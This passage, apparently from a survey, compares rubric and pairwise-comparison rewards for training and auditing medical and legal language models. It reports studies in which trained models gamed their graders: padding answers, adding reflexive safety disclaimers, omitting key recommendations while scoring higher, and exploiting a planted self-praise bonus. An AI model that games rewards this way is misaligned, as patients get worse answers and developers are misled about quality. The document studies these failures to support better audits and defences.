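One reason is that macro-F1 doesn't separate undeserved credit from credit wrongly withheld. Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, gave undeserved credit on 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria, judged against the expert panel's majority. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 4.8% and 5.5%. The experts had marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which hadn't been trained against either grader. Training a model against GPT-4o-mini probably widened the gap, as the model learned to write the kinds of answer that its grader overrated.

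The panel wasn't clearly more accurate than the strong grader, though. Its members' macro-F1 scores against the same medical experts were 79.7 to 80.9, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B's, so some of the 15–21% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been deserved. The evidence that GPT-4o-mini was exploited is much stronger, because the HealthBench score fell as well.

### When the rubric misses the damage

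The researchers next compared the original model with the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B, using answers to 500 prompts. When the panel of three graders had the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The graders also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics, and the researchers repeated this with HealthBench's prompts.

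| Quality | Change after training, RubricHub prompts | Change after training, HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics rewarded the model for adding content and rarely penalised it for adding the wrong content. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria only 8.6%. It is easier to list facts that an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead someone. During training, the model's average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, such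 as advice to consult a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add these to almost any answer without understanding the case.

Presence criteria carry less of the weight in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics (76.1%), and the reversal was weaker on HealthBench. The panel without rubrics preferred the original model on 57% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 82% of RubricHub prompts, excluding ties. This fits the researchers' explanation, but answers to HealthBench prompts also grew less in length during training, which could explain some of the difference.

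### How much did the answers really get worse?

No physician compared the original and trained models' answers, and the grading panel's instructions favoured short answers. When grading without the rubrics, the panel had to rate conciseness as a separate quality. It was also told to score an answer that listed many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one.

The scale for factual correctness was based on the number of errors, regardless of the answer's length. An answer with one or two minor errors earned a 5, and one with three or four errors earned a 3. An answer with one wrong claim out of 10 would therefore score higher than an answer with three wrong out of 30, although the error rate is the same.

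As the model met more presence criteria on a prompt, the number of false claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false didn't (−0.01). Much of the drop in correctness may therefore reflect longer answers rather than less reliable claims. Counting false claims is still reasonable, because three can do more harm than one, but the drop doesn't show that the model's medical knowledge got worse.

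The link to presence criteria is also only a correlation. The researchers didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance of criteria, and they ran each combination of subject and grader only once. The 90.2% figure describes machine-generated rubrics, so HealthBench's 76.1% is a better guide to what physicians write.

### Missing criteria, or the way points add up?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal but attributed it to adding up points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on machine-generated medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of physician-written criteria from HealthBench. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria written for individual conversations, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria, which apply across many conversations.

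One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' consensus criteria. One of these required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

To see what the rubrics rewarded, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming one more specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. A model could therefore leave out its most important recommendation and still score higher by naming one more specific item.

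The researchers then kept the wording of the criteria but changed the scoring. When the model had to meet every criterion in a group to earn credit for any of them, its score on the consensus criteria was 34.9 instead of 26.0. When the grader gave one overall score for the whole list, it was 36.7. Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped, with a score of 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the low score.

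These results support part of the argument. The changes recovered about a third of the 28-point loss, but missing criteria could account for some of the rest, so the claim that "the medical criteria are not to blame" goes too far. The researchers' own method, ProRubric, groups criteria by stage of care and cancels a group's credit if the answer meets a set condition, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8, no better than grading with a single overall score.

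### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why a reward model's mistakes about very good answers do the most harm. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

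where $\pi_0$ is the probability before training, $r$ is the reward, and a smaller $\beta$ lets training change the model more. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising an answer's reward from 0.5 to 1 multiplies its relative probability by about 148. The trained model seldom gives answers with low rewards, so their exact order hardly matters. But if the reward model puts a bad answer at the top, the trained model will give it often.

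Rubrics were less accurate when the answers came from a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics and separately choose the better answer in each pair. The rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's choices on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Good answers often tie because they meet the same criteria, and ties counted as errors, so 40.3% doesn't mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing.

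In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 compared them and revised the rubric, adding a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer met it, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. Revising rubrics like this with several pairs of strong answers raised accuracy on the stronger model's pairs to about 49%. In longer training runs, quality also began to fall later, but it still fell.

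An audit that uses only easy pairs would therefore miss the errors that do the most harm in training.

### Do comparisons resist gaming better?

Reward models trained on comparisons can also be gamed. They can learn to reward any feature that raters prefer, and experts often prefer longer answers. Zhang and colleagues tested both rubrics and pairwise preferences as rewards for training a model in medicine, but GPT-4.1, rather than experts, wrote the rubrics and chose between answers. GPT-4.1 also judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of Qwen3-8B.

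| Source of the reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of the model's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| The same, plus comparisons of a stronger model's answers | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Initial rubrics | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics revised with varied, strong answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Adding comparisons of stronger answers raised the win rate by about four points but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features that GPT-4.1 favored. But the initial rubrics did no better than the comparisons, so the rubric format alone did not prevent this. The revised rubrics did best, although the reward model trained on comparisons might have improved with more data, since it was trained on about 10,000 pairs and other developers have used millions of examples.

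Comparisons can also fail to detect gaming in a model trained on rubrics. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave their grader a fault, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves. After training on instruction-following tasks with this bonus, Qwen3-4B scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 without it. But the model trained with the bonus scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers (10.5, compared with 8.5). When the researchers repeated the experiment with HealthBench's medical prompts, the model trained with the bonus did worse on Arena-Hard as well, so the comparisons did detect the problem there.

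Different graders can also reach opposite conclusions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two graders compare answers from the original and trained models without a rubric. In medicine, both graders preferred the original in most pairs (65.7% and 93.6%). In science they disagreed, with one preferring the original in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%.

A model can't directly learn the weaknesses of an expert comparison that wasn't used in its training. But rubric training can make answers longer, and experts may prefer them for their length. The Scale AI panel preferred the original model's shorter answers, but it was told to penalise padding. Physicians without such instructions might have preferred the trained model, and none of these studies included any.

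### Which defences help?

A more accurate grader reduced false credits in the Scale AI experiment, but developers often choose a cheaper one. Lyu and colleagues found that training with physician-edited rubrics produced better models than training with the unedited drafts, and they attribute part of the gain to models exploiting vague criteria less. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends using exact, automatic checks where possible and showing the grader only the information it needs for each criterion. This should reduce false credit, but many clinical and legal judgments can't be automated this way.

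*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws in the rubric before training starts, an approach that resembles Rubricon's. One language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric. For example, if a rubric asks only for the capital of France, an answer that correctly names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. On nine general test sets, none of them specifically medical or legal, the method raised the rubrics' accuracy at picking the preferred answer from 70.1% to 77.1%.

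Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, instead leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one general criterion, such as "well-organised", earns points only some of the time. When they trained Qwen3-8B on full medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's harder questions climbed to 72% under the training grader, but under a stronger grader it peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% late in training. Leaving out about half the criteria raised that late average to 30.1%. In science, the method raised the late average from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the method.

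Developers can also stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability that the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. This measure stopped improving within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores, so developers could use it to decide when to stop without an outside grader. But because the answers came from the rubric, the measure can't reveal what the rubric omits.

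Length penalties deal with one common symptom. The rule for HealthBench Professional, as *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes it, is

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - 0.0000294\,(\ell - 2000)$$

where $s$ is the rubric score and $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters. Each extra 1,000 characters costs about three percentage points. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues applied the same rate to HealthBench, and one medical model's gain over its original version shrank from 10.0 points to 4.6. Its average answer had grown from 3,250 characters to 5,061.

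But the penalty wouldn't have revealed the reversal in the Scale AI experiment. The model's HealthBench score rose by 9.6 points while its average answer grew by about 1,400 characters. Applying the penalty at the same rate would shrink the gain to 5.6 points, so the trained model would still score higher than the original.

### Why the training rubric can't serve as the audit

An audit that reuses the training rubric can reveal the grader's mistakes but not the rubric's gaps. Finding those gaps requires criteria that were not used in training. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained medical models on 29 general criteria but tested them on physicians' separate rubrics for individual cases, to avoid what they call "circular evaluation". However, they had derived the 29 criteria from HealthBench, which also supplied some of the test rubrics, so a gap in HealthBench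 could have carried over into both. They reduced this risk by also testing on CSEDB, a Chinese medical benchmark with a different set of criteria.

Even an independently written rubric may share the training rubric's weaknesses. Physicians wrote HealthBench without reference to RubricHub, but both sets of rubrics put most of their weight on presence criteria. In the Scale AI experiment, the trained model scored higher on HealthBench than the original model, while graders without a rubric narrowly preferred the original. To tell whether answers have improved, evaluators therefore also need to have them judged without a rubric.

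*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a study of models that write research reports, separated training and testing more fully. It used three outside benchmarks whose criteria people had written or checked, and none of the benchmarks' graders had supplied the training reward. Three people also compared the model's reports with a competitor's without knowing which model had written them. They judged only 30 pairs, too few to detect a small difference, and didn't compare the model with its own earlier version. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) made a blind comparison, on 150 prompts, of answers from before and after training, but its human judges weren't experts.

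An audit can also lose its independence after training if developers keep adjusting a system to raise its score on that audit. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system built from several AI agents, studied how answer length affected the system's HealthBench Professional score. The developers then told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and its average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789. Shorter answers may well be more useful to clinicians, but a higher score after this change is weaker evidence of better medicine, because the developers had fitted the answers to the scoring rule.

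## How can the two formats be combined?

Experts can compare answers using a rubric, or choose between answers first and mark the criteria afterwards. Developers can also turn experts' choices or comments into new criteria, or use comparisons to rank answers with equal rubric scores. Researchers have tested few of these combinations with experts. Language models supplied many of the comparisons and criteria, so most of the evidence concerns graders and rubric-based rewards.

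### Comparing answers with a rubric as a guide

In the simplest combination, an expert reads the rubric and both answers, then picks the better answer without adding up points. The rubric reminds the expert to check for a drug interaction, for example, but the expert can still give weight to something outside the rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics this way as a next step after JudgmentBench, but they didn't test it with their lawyers.

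*CriterAlign* (2026) tested a similar idea with language models that predicted which of two coding answers people preferred. Marking each answer separately and adding up the results matched people's choices 47.5% of the time, or 49.6% with weighted criteria. Comparing the two answers on each criterion raised this to 61.8%, but the two methods also built their criteria differently, so comparing may not explain the whole gain. A model that chose between the answers without criteria reached 60.4%, so the criteria initially added little. Filtering out unstable criteria and adding guidance about human preferences then raised accuracy to 66.3%.

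This design assumes that experts consult the rubric but still judge for themselves. LegalRewardBench's annotators were told to compare responses mainly by the rubric, so their choices could miss whatever it omits. An auditor could measure the rubric's influence by showing it to only half of the experts. If the two halves choose differently on the same pairs, the choices made with the rubric aren't an independent check on it.

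### Choosing first and marking afterwards

Experts can choose between two answers before they see the rubric, so that it can't influence their choice. They then score both answers against it, and the auditor studies the pairs in which the preferred answer has the lower score.

Shah and colleagues used a version of this design to test the rubrics themselves. Their clinicians picked the best and worst notes before writing any criteria. A grader then scored both notes three times, and a rubric passed only if

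$$\min_j S_j(\text{best}) > \max_j S_j(\text{worst})$$

where $S_j$ is the score in run $j$. Even the best note's lowest score had to beat the worst note's highest. On the accepted rubrics, the median gap between the two notes was 83 points out of 100. But the researchers had already thrown out rubrics that didn't separate these notes, so a gap was guaranteed. The test also uses only the extremes, and a rubric that separates a good note from a useless one may not separate two good notes.

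Experts may also mark the criteria to fit the choice they have just made, which would make the rubric look better than it is. Sadler described university teachers doing this. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites similar research, but also evidence that people don't always do this. At a 2017 computational linguistics conference, reviewers' overall recommendations had a correlation of 0.59 with their scores for substance but only 0.01 with their scores for soundness, though the soundness scores may have varied too little to correlate with anything. It is safest for a second expert to mark the criteria without knowing which answer the first one chose.

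When choices and scores conflict, the auditor needs to know whether the rubric has the wrong weights or lacks a criterion. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a method that helps by searching for weights that would make an evaluator's marks agree with their choices. Suppose a physician prefers an answer that is one point better on accuracy and two points worse on clarity. A weighted sum reproduces this choice only if accuracy has more than twice the weight of clarity. If the physician then prefers an answer that is one point worse on accuracy and one point better on clarity, clarity must have the larger weight. No weights fit both choices, so changing the weights can't fix the rubric. The physician may care about something that isn't on the list, or may have been inconsistent.

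The paper tried this on 80 evaluators from MultiPref, a collection of human preferences, using one to eight of each evaluator's early choices. Some choices did not fit any set of weights. Weights that did fit still needed to be checked on new pairs, because many sets of weights can fit so few choices.

### Turning choices into criteria

Lyu and colleagues built rubrics from physicians' choices. Three physicians judged each of the 7,034 pairs. GPT-5.1 then used the question, both answers and the majority's choice to draft 7 to 20 criteria for each pair. One physician flagged wrong, vague or missing criteria, and a second checked the changes. If they disagreed, the rubric went back for another round. About 75% of the rubrics needed one round, and none needed more than three.

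The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the drafts and on the revised rubrics. They also condensed the revised rubrics into 119 general principles, which GPT-5.1 turned into criteria for each question.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | Medical reasoning | Medical safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Machine drafts | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
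| Criteria from general principles | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |

The physicians' revisions to the rubrics raised the trained models' scores by about four points on HealthBench and seven on reasoning, but the unrevised drafts led to better scores on safety and ethics. The general principles worked as well as the revised rubrics on HealthBench, which suggests that physicians' work on one set of questions can carry over to others. These results are benchmark scores, not physicians' judgments of the models' answers.

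Experts who edit a draft may overlook what is missing from it. *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of professional tasks, also starts from machine drafts. Experts refine them, and at least one other expert reviews the result. Having some experts list their criteria before seeing the draft would show how much the draft limits them.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, derived criteria from pairs of answers without having experts choose between them. During training, they paired answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to find differences that the human-written rubric didn't cover and turn them into weighted criteria. Eight pairs per prompt produced about eight new criteria, which they added to the original rubric for that training step.

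The method rests on the assumption that an answer's true quality $U$ is a weighted sum of criteria. The rubric's score $R$ then differs from it only by the criteria that the rubric lacks:

$$U - R = \sum_{i \in \text{missing}} w_i m_i$$

Rezaei and colleagues prove that the resulting error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding valid criteria therefore lowers the maximum error. But the proof doesn't apply when features interact, as in the example of ibuprofen and warfarin.

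On held-out science and mathematics problems with expert-written rubrics, the trained model scored 39.2 with the original rubrics and 41.4 to 41.5 with added criteria from pairs of answers. Most of this gain didn't depend on comparing answers, because criteria that o3-mini derived from single answers raised the score to 40.9. Comparing answers helped more on AlpacaEval, a general test in which a language model picks the better of two answers. The win rate there was 46.4% with the original rubrics, 48.1% with criteria from single answers, and 54 to 55% with criteria from pairs.

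In this method, o3-mini has to decide on its own which differences matter. In an audit, developers could give it pairs that experts had already judged and ask it what might explain the experts' choices. An expert would still need to confirm the explanation, since a model could easily attribute a physician's choice to a warning that the physician never noticed.

### Turning comments into criteria

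A comment contains more information than a choice, because the expert points to a passage and explains what is wrong with it. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a rubric from a collection of comments. To test the rubric, the model used it to predict what the reviewer had written about each marked passage, and a judge compared the prediction with the real comment. Where they differed, the model revised the criteria it had used. After ten rounds, the researchers kept the version that did best on a separate set of comments.

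Across nine tasks, predictions scored 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the refined one. Most of the improvement came from the first rubric. On medical chats, the score rose only from 6.62 to 7.31.

The medical result provides little evidence about physicians' unwritten standards, because a language model wrote the comments from HealthBench's criteria. The task was therefore partly to recover a rubric that already existed. Only two of the nine tasks, on research proposals and student essays, used human-written comments. A language model also did all the scoring. The method still looks useful for hospitals and law firms, where senior staff comment on drafts every day, but it needs to be tested on their comments.

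### Breaking ties with comparisons

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons only when rubric scores were equal. Three language models wrote criteria for each medical question, and a fourth kept only those that all three supported. A grader then gave each answer +1 for every criterion the answer covered correctly, 0 for each it missed and −1 for each it got wrong.

Ties can still hide important differences. On three criteria, an answer with two correct points and one error has the same average score as an answer with one correct point and two omissions. A physician might strongly prefer the second answer if the error were a wrong dose.

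Ties are also a problem during training, because the model writes eight answers to each question and learns from the differences between their scores. It learns nothing when all eight scores are equal, so in those cases Zhu and colleagues split the answers into four pairs and had Qwen3-32B compare each pair in both orders. If Qwen3-32B picked the same answer both times, training favoured that answer over the other.

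The comparisons broke few ties. All eight answers had equal scores in 847 groups, which contained 3,388 pairs. Qwen3-32B made a consistent choice in 120 of those pairs, or 3.5%, affecting 90 groups. The average medical score hardly changed, from 51.51 to 51.76. The average on three general tests rose from 62.96 to 74.27, but about ten of those eleven points came from one test of following instructions. The 90 groups were about 0.6% of the roughly 15,500 in training, and the researchers trained each version once, so much of the gain could be chance variation between runs.

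Two medical experts rated the criteria for 17 questions, but no expert made any of the comparisons. The two experts judged 99.3% of the criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of the criteria from a single model.

Tie-breaking also assumes the rubric is right whenever scores differ. In the fever example, the answer with the paracetamol overdose scored higher, so experts would never have compared the two answers under this method. An audit that uses experts to break ties should therefore also give them some pairs with unequal scores.

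### What each format costs

A comparison costs expert time for every new pair. A rubric costs more at first, but a grader can then apply it to any number of answers. If writing a rubric takes $T$ minutes, checking the grader takes $V$ minutes per prompt, and comparing one pair takes $t$ minutes, the rubric breaks even after

$$n = \frac{T + V}{t}$$

pairs on the same prompt. JudgmentBench's lawyers took 1.92 minutes per comparison. If writing a rubric takes an hour, which is an assumption, it breaks even after about 31 pairs, before the cost of checking the grader. If a lawyer also marks five answers by hand to check the grader, at 4.73 minutes each, the figure rises to about 44.

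Without a grader, the rubric never breaks even, because marking two answers by hand takes about five times as long as comparing them.

Reported times and costs for writing rubrics vary widely. Shah and colleagues' clinicians spent 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric, and those rubrics were short. In that time, Yang and colleagues' lawyers could make about nine comparisons, and MedSonor's physicians, who took 45 seconds each, could make 24. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, paid about $154,000 for 872 rubrics with reference answers, or $177 per item, with three experts working on each. Yang and colleagues valued most of their lawyers' time at $125 an hour, or $4 per comparison. At that rate, one LexRubric item costs as much as 44 comparisons, though lawyers' pay probably differs between the two studies.

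Revising machine drafts appears to take much less time. Lyu and colleagues report 632.2 hours of physicians' time, or 5.4 minutes per question. If this includes the three initial comparisons, the physicians had very little time to check 7 to 20 criteria.

The break-even point matters only when the answers change. Once experts have compared a fixed set of pairs, developers can test any number of reward models on them without further work from experts. Rubrics save time when a developer keeps producing new answers to the same prompts, as happens in training.

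### A worked audit of a medical reward model

*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) shows why a medical reward may need both tests. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions about hospital patients, with rubrics based on what the care team did next. It scored 84.9% on these rubrics, against 77.8% for GPT-5, and its largest lead was in completeness. But its answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. The researchers attribute the length to a reward that favours exhaustive lists of clinical steps. The rubric score can't show whether doctors would want such long answers, so the researchers also collected blinded preferences from physicians.

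Suppose a developer wants to audit a reward model that gives each medical answer a single score (the numbers in this example are invented). The auditor collects 200 prompts that were not used in training, with two answers to each. One group of physicians writes the rubrics, and a grader that the auditor has checked against physicians uses them to score the answers. Three other physicians compare each pair without seeing the rubrics, the scores or the names of the models, and the majority determines which answer is preferred. For simplicity, there are no ties. The developer has decided in advance that the reward model must reach 75% agreement with each format.

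| | Reward model agrees with the physicians | Reward model disagrees with the physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the rubric | 126 pairs | 38 pairs |
| Disagrees with the rubric | 12 pairs | 24 pairs |

The reward model agrees with the rubrics on 164 of the 200 pairs (82%) and with the physicians on 138 (69%), so it passes only the rubric audit. With 200 pairs, the 69% could be off by about six points either way, so failing the physician audit isn't conclusive on its own. But on the 50 pairs where the rubrics and physicians conflict, the reward model agrees with the rubrics 38 times, which would very rarely happen by chance. It has probably learned something that the rubrics reward and physicians don't.

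The auditor should first read the 24 pairs on which the reward model fails both tests. The rubric scores match the physicians' preferences on these pairs, so they are the most likely to reveal real faults in the model. For instance, if the model often prefers an answer with an added but incorrect dose, the developer can collect more training pairs of that kind.

The 126 pairs that pass both tests are good evidence for the reward model if its accuracy is also high on pairs of similar length. They don't show that the preferred answers are safe.

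A physician should first check the grader's marks on the 38 pairs that pass only the rubric test. If the marks are correct, the physicians who compared the answers can explain their choice. They may have noticed an overdose that no criterion covers, in which case the rubric and the reward model both favoured the worse answer. Or they may have preferred a shorter answer and missed an error that the rubric penalised, in which case the reward model was right.

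On the 12 pairs that pass only the comparison test, the rubric may have penalised a sound alternative treatment. Alternatively, good writing may have led both the physicians and the reward model to prefer an answer that contains an error. The adjusted ranking in *Preferred, Not Safer* would resolve such conflicts in favour of the ratings, but here a physician who took no part in either test should check the disputed claim.

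Suppose this review finds that the physicians were right on 24 of the 38 pairs and the rubric on 8, with 6 unresolved. Of the other 12 pairs, the physicians were right on 7 and the rubric on 5. The reward model then chose correctly on 126 + 8 + 7 = 141 of the 194 resolved pairs, or 73%, which is just below the developer's standard.
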